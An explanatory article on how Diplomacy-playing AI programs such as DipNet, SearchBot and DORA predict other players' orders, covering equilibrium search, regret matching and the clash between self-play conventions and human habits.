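# How Diplomacy-playing AI systems model other players' intentions

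## The game, and what it means to model another player

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each of whom commands one of the great powers of Europe in the years before the First World War: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. Allan Calhamer, an American, completed it in 1954. Players move armies and fleets across a map, and before every move they discuss their plans in private, though the rules don't require them to do what they say. Computer scientists have written programs to play the game since the 1980s. A chess program can play well by assuming that its one opponent will always make the most damaging move available, but a Diplomacy player faces six rivals, needs help from at least one of them, and has to work out who will give it and for how long.

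### The rules

The map has 75 provinces, and 34 of them are supply centres. A player who controls 18 supply centres, a bare majority, wins. Russia starts with four and every other power with three, which leaves twelve unowned. A power may keep one unit, an army or a fleet, for each centre it controls, so capturing a centre from another power lets the attacker add a unit and forces the victim to remove one. Players draw their countries at random, and Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), the sixth edition of the rulebook, describes that draw as the only element of chance in the game.

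Each turn represents half a year, either spring or autumn, and supply centres change hands only after the autumn turn. Players negotiate, for about fifteen minutes at a table, and then each secretly writes one order for every unit: hold its position, move to a neighbouring province, support another unit or, for a fleet at sea, convoy an army across the water. Everyone reveals their orders at the same time. All of a player's orders for a turn make up that player's action. A unit has 26 legal orders on average and a player may own as many as 17 units, so *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) estimates that a player often has more than 10²⁰ possible actions on a turn. No program can go through them all, so whatever it predicts about the other players, it has to pick out a few plausible actions.

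All units are equally strong, and only one can occupy a province, so when one unit attacks another, neither moves. Players call this a standoff. To break through, the attacker needs support from a second unit next to the target, which gives up its own move to strengthen the attack. Together they defeat a lone defender, which must retreat or leave the board. But the defender can have support as well, and a power with three or four units and neighbours on several sides seldom has enough to overwhelm anyone alone. It can get help from other powers, because a unit may support another power's unit. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, call cooperation "almost essential" to victory, even though only one player can win.

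### An attack that rests on a promise

Suppose a German army is in Silesia and a Russian army is in neighboring Prussia. If the German army attacks alone, the strengths are equal at one each, and it stays where it is. If England orders its fleet in the Baltic Sea, which also borders Prussia, to support the attack, the attack has a strength of two, the Russian army has to retreat and the German army moves in. The rulebook uses the same position as an example of simple support, but there the fleet is also German, so Germany doesn't have to trust another player.

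England has promised the support, but it must write exactly the right order, because a support order counts only when it matches the move the other unit actually makes. Even an honest ally can fail, since a Russian attack on the English fleet from a province other than Prussia would cancel ("cut") the support. The Baltic also borders Berlin, a German supply centre that Germany has left empty in order to attack, so England can sail in and keep it instead of supporting. Players call this a stab, meaning an attack on someone who had reason to expect cooperation.

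Germany could play safe and bring the army back to Berlin. If England also orders its fleet to Berlin, neither unit moves and Berlin remains German. If England was sincere, Germany has given up a good attack. Germany must choose before seeing England's orders.

### Talk, silence and the final score

In full-press Diplomacy, the ordinary form of the game, players negotiate privately before each turn, usually in pairs. They can discuss anything, including orders, truces and who is lying to whom. "Nothing said is binding," as Calhamer (1975) put it in *Introduction to Diplomacy*. The rulebook even uses a lie to teach standoffs, in an example where a Russian player tells Germany that he is leaving Prussia and then holds. Talk still matters because players keep many of their agreements, and some are easy to keep. Calhamer recommends treaties in which two neighbours both stay out of a strip of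 provinces without supply centres. A surprise attack through the strip captures no supply centre on its first move, so the victim has time to respond.

No-press Diplomacy is the same game without messages. Players still communicate through their orders, which everyone sees once they are revealed. An unrequested support order can propose an alliance. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes players who write orders that cannot work, purely as signals. For example, Russia might suggest that France attack England by ordering an army in St Petersburg to support a move from Paris to London, even though the Russian army cannot reach London.

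Most games end without a winner, either because the survivors agree to a draw or because the organisers stop play at a fixed date. Two scoring systems are common. Draw-size scoring divides the points equally among the survivors. Sum-of-squares scoring gives each player the square of their number of supply centres, divided by the sum of everyone's squares. If a game stops with five survivors on 12, 10, 6, 4 and 2 centres, draw-size scoring gives each of them 20 per cent, while sum-of-squares scoring gives the leader 48 per cent and the smallest power 1.3 per cent. The weakest player has much more reason to accept a draw under draw-size scoring, so a forecast of that player's behaviour has to take the scoring into account. Under both systems the shares add up to one, so the average over seven players is 1/7, or about 0.143.

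### Policies, values and equilibria

A player's expected score is the share of the points that player would get on average from a given board position. A value function is a learned estimate of this score for each player. A policy gives the probability of each action a player might take in a given position. For example, in one position a policy might give England a 0.6 probability of supporting the attack and a 0.4 probability of moving on Berlin.

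Put invented expected scores on the example, and let them include everything that follows on later turns:

| | England supports the attack | England moves on Berlin |
|---|---|---|
| Germany attacks Prussia | Germany 0.20, England 0.16 | Germany 0.08, England 0.20 |
| Germany guards Berlin | Germany 0.14, England 0.14 | Germany 0.14, England 0.12 |

Let p be the probability that England keeps the promise. Attacking has an expected score of 0.20p + 0.08(1 − p) for Germany, and guarding scores 0.14 whatever England does. A best response is the action with the highest expected score against a given prediction of the other players' actions. Germany's best response is to attack if p is above 0.5 and to guard if p is below 0.5, which is easy to calculate given a value for p.

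An equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In the table's equilibrium, England supports half the time and Germany attacks a third of the time. Germany then earns 0.14 from either choice and England about 0.147 from either, so neither has a reason to change. Both would earn more if the promise were kept, at 0.20 and 0.16, but that outcome is not an equilibrium because England would earn still more by taking Berlin.

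In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, a player needs only an equilibrium strategy. In an example from Calhamer, Italy owns Tunis and Naples and has one fleet that can defend either, while a Turkish fleet threatens both. If the two fleets head for the same place, neither moves; if they choose different places, Turkey takes a centre. If Italy chooses by tossing a coin, Turkey succeeds exactly half the time, however clever the Turkish player is, so Italy needs no model of Turkey to guarantee this result. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), the technical appendix to a paper on Meta's program Cicero, notes that an equilibrium policy cannot lose on average in a balanced two-player zero-sum game, but does not guarantee a good result outside such games.

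Diplomacy is also zero-sum across all seven players, since their shares add up to one. But any two players can gain together at the expense of the other five, and then one of the two can gain at the expense of the other. Games like this, in which players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, are called mixed-motive games. In such a game, Germany can't protect its chance of taking Prussia by tossing a coin, because that chance depends on what this particular English player is going to do.

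Programs get their policies and value functions from two main kinds of training. In imitation learning, a program trains on recorded games until it gives high probability to the orders that people wrote. In self-play, it plays very many games against copies of itself and shifts towards whatever scored well. According to Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the Cicero paper, self-play can solve any finite two-player zero-sum game with enough computing power. There is no such guarantee where cooperation matters, because the copies may settle on habits that no human ally shares.

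### What "modelling intentions" can mean

The claim that a program models other players' intentions can mean several things, some much more demanding than others.

In the weakest sense, modelling another player means predicting their next orders. Germany might look up a hundred similar positions in old games and find that the English fleet gave its support in sixty of them. With p at 0.6, the attack is worth 0.152, slightly more than guarding Berlin, so Germany can decide correctly without knowing why English players behave as they do. A survey of the field, *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), classes this kind of counting as "policy reconstruction". A neural network trained on a hundred thousand games is far better than a tally because it can generalise to positions that were not in its training data, but its output is also a probability for each action.

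Predicting orders from what was said is harder, because players who mean to seize Berlin also promise support. If nine in ten sincere players promise it and seven in ten treacherous ones do too, a promise raises p only from 0.60 to about 0.66. Silence is far more informative, since it lowers p to one third, and the army should then go home. A program that reads messages has to learn how reliable each player's promises are, and it has to turn a vague assurance about the north into a probability for one order to one fleet. In no-press play, the program has to use the previous turn's orders instead of messages.

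A program could do both of these things without representing what England wants. Representing it would let the program make predictions in positions without precedent and work out which offer might change England's mind. Calhamer advises human negotiators to reason this way, by imagining that they are playing the other country and asking what proposals they would welcome from their own. A player who does this can correctly work out what a sensible Russia would want and still be wrong about the person playing Russia. Calhamer warns that Germany cannot count on Russia to keep a bargain merely because it suits them both, since there are fools as well as "dastards", and fools are sometimes more dangerous because they are less predictable.

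The most demanding sense of modeling another player is representing what that player believes about you. By the table, England gains from moving on Berlin only if Germany attacks more than one time in three. England's choice therefore depends on how likely it thinks a German attack is, and Germany needs to estimate that belief to predict England's move. Much of the talk in a good game is an attempt to change such beliefs. Calhamer warns that a player who makes no alliances may provoke a pre-emptive attack simply because the others grow suspicious. Lying deliberately also requires some idea of what the listener will come to believe, but a program can produce a false promise without any such idea, by copying the kind of thing players write.

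*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda, makes a similar division. It separates understanding another agent's behaviour from understanding its preferences, and both from "recursive beliefs", meaning beliefs about beliefs. It notes that psychologists call the ability to understand others' mental states theory of mind. Its definition of understanding also covers an agent that has adapted to how others behave without explicitly predicting what they will do. A program might guard Berlin at the right moments for years without containing anything that corresponds to "England wants Berlin". Good play alone cannot show whether a program makes such predictions or has only adapted, so one has to look at how the program works, or change one thing at a time (the message, the scoring, what England has been told) and see whether the prediction changes as it should.

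In Cicero's design, "intent" refers more narrowly to the planned actions of the sender and recipient that guide the wording of a message.

### Where such a model can come from

A system's designers may build in its model of other players, for example as a rule that lowers a rival's trustworthiness rating after each broken promise, or a formula for what each country stands to gain. Anyone can read such a model and see which of the four senses it meets, but it covers only the situations its designers foresaw.

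A program's model of other players may come from human games. A program that imitates people picks up their alliances and openings, along with their grudges, blunders and lies. The quality of its forecasts alone does not show whether it has learned anything about motives or only which orders tend to follow which positions and messages.

Or the program may have learned to model other players through play. Nobody tells it anything about them, but if it misjudges them it scores badly, and training makes it less likely to play that way again. Similarly, one hypothesis about evolution is that intelligence grew through competition with other members of the group, who were also becoming cleverer. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) explores the related idea that competition and cooperation among artificial agents can keep creating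 new problems, each arising from the solution to the last.

Real programs mix the three, which raises the question of which part produced a given prediction. The program that Gray and colleagues built in 2020 learned a policy and a value function from human games. On each turn, it ran a search procedure, written by its designers, that started from the learned policy and looked for an equilibrium. Its forecast of England's moves therefore depends partly on how thousands of people played England and partly on the designers' assumption that England will try to raise its own score.

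## Learning to predict orders from human games, 2019 to 2020

Until 2019 the strongest Diplomacy programs followed hand-written rules, and the best of them was Albert, by Jason van Hal. That year Paquette and colleagues, most of them at the Mila institute in Montreal, released DipNet, a neural network that learned no-press Diplomacy from records of human games. DeepMind and Facebook AI Research both built on it in 2020. All three groups trained a network to estimate what orders a person would give for a given country and board position. DipNet played those orders, whereas the two later systems used the estimates to search for better ones.

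### DipNet: playing what people would play

The training data came from 156,468 anonymised games, of which only 33,279 were no-press. About two thirds were full-press games whose messages were not included in the data, so the network learned largely from people who had been talking to one another.

DipNet takes as input the current board and the orders from the last movement phase, the part of a turn in which units move. The designers encoded each order to show who was helping whom, and against whom. If an army in Marseille supports a move from Paris to Burgundy, the input lists the owner of the supporting army, the owner of the army it helps and the power, if any, that occupies Burgundy. The designers therefore chose the categories of friend and opponent, and the network learned from the games what tends to follow from them. Paquette and colleagues report that one phase of orders was enough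 to infer the current relations between the powers. But when they gave the network the board alone, its accuracy on single orders fell only from 61.3 to 60.3 per cent. Either the position already reveals most of these relations, or the network made little use of the signals that players send through their orders.

Each layer of the network passes information between neighbouring provinces. A second part then produces the country's orders one unit at a time. Each order depends on the earlier ones, so a support order can match the move it is meant to help.

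The network predicted 61.3 per cent of orders correctly in games it had not trained on. This figure is generous because, before each prediction, the network received the person's real orders for the preceding units. When it used its own guesses for those units instead, it got 47.5 per cent of orders right. It got a country's whole action right 23.5 per cent of the time. An untrained network restricted to legal orders got 6.6 per cent of single orders right. No predictor could come near 100 per cent, because people in the same position often choose differently.

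During a game, DipNet draws orders for its own country from this policy. It could also predict other countries' orders this way, but it never does, because nothing in the program would use the predictions. It supports a neighbour when human players in similar positions tended to do so, and any expectation about the neighbour's next move is only implicit in the policy.

Learning to predict orders from human games was enough for DipNet to beat hand-written programs such as Albert. One DipNet among six copies of Albert won 28.9 per cent of 208 games outright. One Albert among six copies of DipNet won 5.8 per cent of 278 games and lost all its centres in 81.3 per cent.

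Paquette and colleagues then tried to improve the network by self-play. One network played all seven countries for about a million steps, and training made an action more likely when the result was better than the network had estimated. Half of the reward came from gaining and losing supply centres during the game and half from the final result. In a mixed tournament, the imitation-only version was rated 28.1 and the self-play version 27.4, too close to show whether self-play had helped. The self-play version did do better in games where one copy of either version played against six copies of the other.

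Self-play changed how the network cooperated. Paquette and colleagues measured how often a support for another power was effective, meaning that the attack or defence would have failed without it. When copies of the imitation network played each other, 10.2 per cent of these supports were effective. After self-play, the figure was 5.3 per cent, even though the network supported other powers more often. People managed 7.7 per cent without messages and 23.6 per cent with them. Self-play had apparently removed some of the coordination that the network had learned from people.

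*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) later summarised the outcome of self-play training as stronger play against other self-play agents and weaker play against agents that imitate people. The one-against-six games show little sign of the weaker play. When Gray and colleagues put one self-play DipNet among six copies of the original, which was trained to imitate people, it scored 18.9 per cent, compared with 14.3 per cent for an average player.

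### Best responses to sampled opponents

In *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) trained a DipNet-style network at DeepMind. They found that it sometimes ordered every unit to hold, turn after turn, until the game ran out of time, even against opponents who moved at random. Records of human games contain the same orders when a player abandons a game.

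The remedy was to start from the imitation network and repeatedly replace its choices with ones closer to a best response to what the other players are likely to do. An exact best response is impractical to compute because the expected score of one player's action depends on what the six others order in the same turn. Together, the seven players have between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ legal combinations of orders, and the value of each combination depends on how the rest of the game goes.

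Anthony and colleagues therefore approximate it, with a procedure they call Sampled Best Response. It looks for an improvement in the current turn only and leaves the future to a value function. It considers a small set of candidate actions, which it draws from a policy. And it draws a few sets of orders for the six opponents from a policy for them, then scores each candidate by its average result:

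score(c) = [v(c, b₁) + … + v(c, b_B)] / B

Here c is a candidate action, b₁ to b_B are the sampled sets of opponents' orders, and v is the value function's estimate for the player after the game resolves all the orders. Every candidate faces the same sampled opponents, so none can score better just because it drew easier opponents' orders. In training, the program used 16 candidates and only two sets of opponents' orders.

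Two draws is a very small sample. In the earlier example, where Germany attacks Prussia with promised English support or guards Berlin, suppose the policy gives England a 0.6 probability of keeping its word. England keeps its word in both draws 36 per cent of the time, and Germany attacks. It breaks its word in both 16 per cent of the time, and Germany guards. In the remaining 48 per cent, the draws disagree and the two actions tie at 0.14. An exact calculation would attack every time. Anthony and colleagues found that this noise has some benefit, because players who move simultaneously need to be unpredictable. When they tested it in Colonel Blotto, a small game in which players divide coins among several fields, repeated exact best responses made no progress, while sampled ones did.

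Training alternates between playing games with these responses and fitting the network to the actions chosen and the results. In the simplest of the three versions, the opponents' orders come from the latest network. The other two follow fictitious play, in which each player responds to the whole history of the others' strategies. The version that did best against other trained agents picks one past copy of the network at random and draws all six opponents' orders from it.

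A single new agent of any of the three kinds scored between 19.4 and 26.4 per cent against six copies of DipNet, while a single DipNet scored between 0.8 and 2.3 per cent against six of the new agents. The tests used DipNet as a stand-in for human players because the agents did not play against people. During training, the agents kept improving against a mixed pool of their own kind but soon levelled off against DipNet.

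A comparison of design variants suggests that further training taught the network about opponents that resembled itself. When all 16 candidates came from the original imitation network, the variants averaged 25.5 per cent against DipNet. When all came from the latest network, the average fell to 13.7 per cent, slightly less than an average player's share, although these variants did much better against fellow trained agents. The trained agents had started from a network that imitated people, but this helped them less against DipNet the longer they trained without candidates from that network.

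An opponent designed to exploit the agents could still win up to 48 per cent of its games against six copies of the same agent.

Like DipNet, the finished network chooses its action directly from the board and the most recent orders. Only training uses explicit predictions of the opponents, made with a sampling procedure written by the designers and probabilities and values supplied by the network. Anything the agent has learned about other players is reflected in the actions it prefers.

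### SearchBot: predicting everyone at once

Gray and colleagues at Facebook used the predictions during play. On every turn, their program, SearchBot, calculates a policy for each of the seven players, including itself, and then follows its own.

Gray and colleagues' agent starts from an imitation network called the blueprint, trained on 46,148 games from the website webdiplomacy.net. Paquette and colleagues had trained DipNet only on countries that finished with at least seven supply centres, which makes sense if the network is meant to play like a winner. But a search also needs predictions of the orders of players who are about to lose, so Gray and colleagues kept the losing countries and instead used only the orders of players with above-average ratings. The network also supplies a value function based on sum-of-squares scoring.

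Each turn, SearchBot first lists plausible actions for every player. These are the actions the blueprint rates most probable, usually five for each unit the player has. A country with three units gets 15 candidates out of about 17,000 legal actions. SearchBot never considers actions outside these lists, for itself or for anyone else.

Next, the agent estimates the value of a combination of seven actions. It applies the orders, simulates two or three more movement phases in which all seven players follow the blueprint, and uses the value function's estimates for the resulting position.

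Then it looks for an equilibrium among the listed actions by regret matching, a method that had already worked in poker. In each round every player draws an action from their current policy. The program then asks, for each action on a player's list, how much better or worse it would have done against the six actions that the others drew, and adds the difference to a running total, the action's regret:

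new regret(a) = old regret(a) + v(a, others) − Σ π(a′) v(a′, others)

The sum runs over all the player's listed actions a′, and π(a′) is the current probability of each, so the last term is what the current policy would have scored on average. In the next round, the player chooses each action that has positive regret with probability proportional to that regret. If no action has positive regret, all the listed actions are equally likely.

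In the German and English example, the players start with no regrets, so each chooses between its two options with even odds. Suppose Germany happens to choose the attack and England the move on Berlin. Germany gets 0.08 and would have got 0.14 by guarding. The average is 0.11, so its regrets become −0.03 for attacking and 0.03 for guarding. England's become −0.02 for supporting and 0.02 for moving on Berlin. In the second round, Germany is therefore certain to guard and England is certain to move on Berlin, where it now bounces. Supporting would have been 0.02 better for England. After two such rounds, England's regrets are equal and it again supports half the time. Over many rounds, the players' average policies approach the equilibrium worked out earlier.

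Each player reacts only to the actions drawn in that round, so the work per round grows with the sum of the lists' lengths. Seven lists of 15 actions need 105 evaluations, while evaluating every combination would take about 170 million. SearchBot ran 256 to 4,096 rounds and took two to twenty minutes per turn. It plays an action drawn from the last round's policy. The theory applies to the policy averaged over all rounds, but Gray and colleagues argue that opponents cannot easily exploit the last round's policy because they cannot foresee the random draws that led to it.

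SearchBot greatly simplifies the future by assuming that every player, itself included, will follow the blueprint after the current turn, although it will actually search again. If it attacks a neighbour, the simulated neighbour responds as people typically responded to that board and those recent orders. The program has no record of an alliance that lasted five years or of a grudge older than the last movement phase.

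#### Results against people and programs

SearchBot played 116 anonymous games on webdiplomacy.net and scored 26.6 per cent, with a standard error of 3.2 points, compared with 14.3 per cent for an average player. It won 16 games, drew 43 and lost 57. On the site's rating system, which adjusts for the strength of opponents, it ranked 17th of 901 no-press players. Gray and colleagues fixed serious bugs and updated the model during the three months of play.

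They also ran one copy of each program against six copies of another. BRBot, which they built for comparison, uses the blueprint to predict the six opponents and plays a best response to that prediction, without any equilibrium. The scores are percentages:

| One copy of | vs six DipNets | vs six blueprints | vs six BRBots | vs six SearchBots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 11.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
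| Blueprint | 20.2 | – | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| BRBot | 67.3 | 69.3 | – | 11.1 |
| SearchBot | 51.1 | 52.7 | 17.2 | – |

BRBot easily beats SearchBot when the opponents follow the blueprint, because its prediction is then exactly right and SearchBot is guarding against replies they will never make. Against opponents that search, BRBot's prediction is wrong and its score drops below average. Equilibrium search scores somewhat lower against predictable players in return for being safer against better ones. In a separate test of 25 games, one SearchBot scored 69.3 per cent against six copies of Albert.

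A policy's exploitability is how much an opponent could gain by learning to beat that particular policy. Gray and colleagues estimated it by training a network to play against six copies of a fixed opponent. The network scored at least 54 per cent against the blueprint. SearchBot was too slow for millions of training moves, so they trained a fast imitation of it, and the exploiting network scored at least 42 per cent against that. They expect SearchBot itself to be harder to exploit, but the test could not measure by how much.

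Two human experts, Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, who had finished first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention, played 35 games against each type of bot. In each game, one expert faced six copies of the same bot. The experts scored 39.1 per cent against DipNet, 22.5 per cent against the blueprint and 5.7 per cent against SearchBot. They played SearchBot last, after practising on the weaker bots. All of their points against it came from the five games in which they played France.

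Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion, reviewed seven of the anonymous games and scored them from 2 to 10 out of 10. He admired the tactics, and in one game he thought SearchBot, playing Russia, had successfully signalled an alliance to Turkey. In the worst game, SearchBot played France and kept attacking Germany when it should have helped Italy stop another player from winning. Gray and colleagues saw this failure more than once in endgames, when players own many units. In some of these positions, they confirmed that SearchBot's list of candidate actions contained none that could prevent the defeat. They also suspect that a network given only the board and the latest orders cannot predict well how others will react to being attacked.

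### When opponents do not play the computed equilibrium

SearchBot forecasts the current turn by calculating an equilibrium, and it plays its own part in that equilibrium assuming the other players will play theirs. This can move the forecast far from human habit, as in a search of the game's first turn that Gray and colleagues print. Most Turkish players in the data open by moving the army in Smyrna to Constantinople, and the blueprint gives that opening a probability of 62 per cent. It gives 25 per cent to a more aggressive opening that sends the army to Armenia, on Russia's border. After the search, Armenia has 83 per cent and Constantinople 3 per cent. The estimated difference in Turkey's expected score is about one percentage point (0.138 against 0.128). A person might not notice such a difference, or might care more about staying on good terms with Russia, but it is enough to make the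 search strongly favour Armenia.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, found that regret matching and similar algorithms predicted expert players in no-press Diplomacy with low accuracy. SearchBot was therefore strong, but it predicted its human opponents less accurately than its own imitation network could have. To address this, the paper proposed planning that stays close to how people usually play.

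Regret matching has a weaker theoretical guarantee in seven-player Diplomacy than in two-player poker. With seven players, it guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which nobody would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. Such a pattern may require players to coordinate as if they had an agreement. In practice, Gray and colleagues found that SearchBot's policies came close to a Nash equilibrium among the actions the search considered, and that separate runs of the search produced compatible policies.

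That helps when all seven players run SearchBot. It also means that each bot in the experts' 35 games faced five others that behaved much as it expected, so the results are weak evidence of how SearchBot would do at a table of people. Diplomacy may have several equilibria, and a strategy from one can do badly against strategies from another. Bakhtin and colleagues found strong evidence of this in 2021, when a program trained without human games did badly among players modelled on people.

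Even when a game has only one equilibrium, playing it does not protect a player if the others don't play it too. In the example, Germany attacks a third of the time because it assumes England is loyal half the time. If the English players it meets are loyal 30% of the time, its expected score falls from 0.14 to about 0.132, while always guarding Berlin would have kept it at 0.14. If they are loyal 80% of the time, Germany's expected score rises to about 0.152, but attacking every time would have raised it to 0.176. To do better in either case, Germany would have to know which kind of England it was playing.

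## Self-play without human games, 2021

DipNet, DeepMind's agents and SearchBot all started from records of human games, so their predictions about other players came at least partly from those records. In 2021 Bakhtin and colleagues at Facebook trained an agent, DORA, without human games. It started from random networks and learned no-press Diplomacy entirely by playing against copies of itself. DORA is close to a test of what an agent can learn from a mixed-motive game alone, since any ability to anticipate other players had to come from self-play or from the search procedure that its designers wrote.

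### Learning from a computed equilibrium

DORA has a policy and a value function, each in its own neural network. On every turn of a training game, DORA draws 250 actions for each player from the policy and keeps the 50 most probable. It then runs regret matching, the method SearchBot uses, to approximate an equilibrium among those actions. The players usually follow that equilibrium, but about one time in ten they choose one of their 50 actions at random, which keeps the games varied.

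Both networks learn from the computed equilibrium. The policy shifts towards its probabilities, so the same actions come up more readily next time. The value function shifts towards what the equilibrium is worth:

new V(s) = (1 − α) V(s) + α [r + γ Σ σ(a) V(s′)]

V(s) is the estimate for position s, σ(a) is the equilibrium's probability for one combination of all the players' actions, s′ is the position that combination leads to, and r is any score gained on the way. α sets the step size, and γ discounts later results. In the example of Germany and England, the equilibrium is worth 0.14 to Germany. If the network's estimate were 0.18, the update would lower it towards 0.14. The higher scores from a kept promise do not affect the update.

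DORA's value function was trained to estimate how a game will turn out if seven copies of DORA play on from a position, whereas SearchBot's was trained on how games turned out when people played on.

A program can also learn from human games which legal actions are worth considering. In one game against a person, an earlier version of the agent played France and had an army in Tyrolia, next to Austrian supply centres. Austria had more than four million legal actions, and only two would have dislodged the army. The agent's list of candidate actions included neither, so it overrated France's position, and human opponents soon found the moves it had missed.

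DORA addresses this by adapting a method called double oracle, the "DO" in its name. After finding an equilibrium among the listed actions, the program looks for an unlisted action that would do better against it. It generates about a thousand candidates, each by taking one of the player's likelier actions, picking a province at random and giving new random orders to the player's units around it. If the best candidate gains enough, the program adds it to the list and computes the equilibrium again. In a two-player version of the game, an agent trained this way reached a rating of 1,023, compared with 956 when the new actions were wholly random and 927 when none were added.

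### France against Austria

The two-player version keeps the map and rules but includes only France and Austria. It is a two-player zero-sum game, so there are theoretical grounds for using self-play. Bakhtin and colleagues prove that their procedure reaches an equilibrium in this game if it considers every legal action and stores an exact value for each position. DORA does neither, so the proof covers only an idealised version of it.

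Five strong players of this variant, ranked between 1st and 29th on webdiplomacy.net, played 26 games against DORA, which had learned to play without human examples. They could play as many practice games as they liked beforehand. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73 per cent as France, which usually wins only about a third of games between equally strong programs. Its overall score was 87 per cent, with a standard error of 6 points. After a correction for luck in DORA's random choices, it was 78 per cent, with a standard error of 4 points.

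DORA was still far from an exact equilibrium. Bakhtin and colleagues trained another agent specifically to beat it, and that agent won 90.5 per cent of its games.

### Seven players

In seven-player games, the results depended on which agent was in the majority. One DORA among six copies of SearchBot scored 11.0 per cent, below the average of 14.3 per cent. One SearchBot among six copies of DORA scored 1.1 per cent. The table gives the single agent's score in per cent, with its standard error. The "human-started agent" went through similar self-play training, but its networks had first learned to imitate people, and the resulting human policy continued to propose the actions in its training games.

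| Among six copies of | One DipNet | One SearchBot | One DORA | One human-started agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 49.4 ± 2.6 | 22.8 ± 2.2 | 45.6 ± 2.6 |
| SearchBot | 0.8 ± 0.4 | – | 11.0 ± 1.5 | 36.3 ± 2.4 |
| DORA | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 1.1 ± 0.4 | – | 3.2 ± 0.7 |
| Human-started agent | 0.1 ± 0.0 | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 2.2 ± 0.4 | – |

A lone SearchBot does well among six DipNets but scores almost nothing among six DORAs, which suggests that DORA is not simply a weaker player than SearchBot. DORA's newer network design does not explain the low score, because SearchBot scored only 0.5 per cent when Bakhtin and colleagues retrained its networks with the same design.

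The clearest evidence comes from two training runs of DORA that differed only in their random starting points. A single copy from one run scored 7.5 per cent against six copies from the other, and 3.2 per cent when the runs were swapped. Neither run used human data, so a clash with human habits cannot explain the low scores. Each run had learned a way of playing that worked among its own copies and left outsiders far behind.

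The human-started agent shows how much the starting point matters. It beat SearchBot easily, but it did very badly among DORAs, as DORA did among copies of the human-started agent. More self-play made it worse at playing with agents that resemble people. Its score among six SearchBots fell from 36.3 per cent after 50,000 training updates to 28.4 per cent after 300,000.

### A game with two plans

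Two allies attacking a neighbour together must coordinate which army moves and which supports it. Suppose they cannot talk and have two possible plans. Under plan A, the first ally's army moves and the second's supports it, and under plan B they swap roles. Each ally scores 1 if both follow the same plan and 0 if they don't.

If the partner follows plan A with probability q, choosing A scores q on average and choosing B scores 1 − q. Two untrained copies choose almost at random, but one plan will be slightly ahead by chance. If each copy chooses A 52 per cent of the time, A scores 0.52 and B scores 0.48, so training shifts both copies towards A, which makes A better still. In the end they always choose A and score 1 each. If they had started at 48 per cent, they would have ended on B. Both outcomes are equally good equilibria.

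When the agent plays with people, who choose plan B nine times in ten, it keeps choosing A and averages 0.1. The best response to people, always choosing B, would earn 0.9, and two typical people playing together average 0.82 (0.9² + 0.1²). The agent's value function would still estimate the position at 1, because its training partners always matched its choice. A person who joins a group of such agents also averages 0.1. Because the outsider does equally badly in both cases, the two-plan game does not explain why SearchBot did so much worse among DORAs than DORA did among SearchBots. Perhaps six DORAs coordinate more exactly with one another than six SearchBots do.

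This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) point out in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* that every equilibrium strategy in such a game secures the best guaranteed result, so it does not matter which equilibrium self-play finds. This is why DORA could beat people at France against Austria without knowing anything about them. In several games that need coordination, Lerer and Peysakhovich found that self-play could settle on incompatible conventions. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) describes the same result in a tiny version of the cooperative card game Hanabi, where a signal can come to mean different things in separate training runs.

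An agent can sometimes avoid the trap without data about people. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) studies cooperation with an unfamiliar partner and illustrates it with a lever game. In the version given by *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022), two strangers each pick one of ten levers and get paid only if they pick the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, so agents from separate runs match about one time in nine and average 0.11. If both pick the tenth lever because it is the only one that stands out, they earn 0.9 every time. But in the two-plan game, neither plan stands out. People prefer B out of habit, and an agent can learn this only from evidence about people.

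### DORA among people

The seven-player tests of 2021 used programs in place of people. The following year, much the same team retrained DORA and entered it in a tournament where each game had one program and six human players, who did not know which player was the program. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* reports that DORA scored 13 per cent in 50 games, with a standard error of 3 points, and ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games. This is about an average player's score, although the method had beaten some of the best players of the two-player game.

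The same tournament included an agent trained alongside players that imitated people, so it learned something close to a best response to human habits. It scored 23 per cent, with a standard error of 4 points. The gap is about two standard errors and in the same direction as the gap between 0.1 and 0.9 in the two-plan game. It is much smaller, as expected, because much of Diplomacy does not depend on matching a partner's choice.

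Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which program had played in each. One thought DORA misjudged what people were likely to do. As Turkey, it repeatedly seemed to expect that Russia would not attack, and it did not allow for players who would rather take revenge than make their best move. Another said it attacked too many neighbours at once without considering that they would turn against it. But this expert also saw avoidable blunders when DORA was working alone, which were unrelated to conventions.

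In the Cicero paper, Bakhtin and colleagues attribute DORA's poor results with people to a policy that did not fit the norms and expectations of potential human allies. The mismatch between the two DORA runs strongly supports the idea that self-play settles on its own conventions. It is less certain how much of DORA's score against people these conventions explain, since DORA also played some positions badly.

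### What DORA learned about other players

On one reading, self-play did teach DORA to model other players accurately, but those players were copies of itself. On every turn DORA calculates a policy for all seven countries and acts on it. Six copies playing against one SearchBot coordinate well enough to hold it to a score of 1.1 per cent, which would be hard if they predicted one another poorly. DORA can therefore model other players in the weakest sense, predicting their next orders, as long as they are also copies of DORA.

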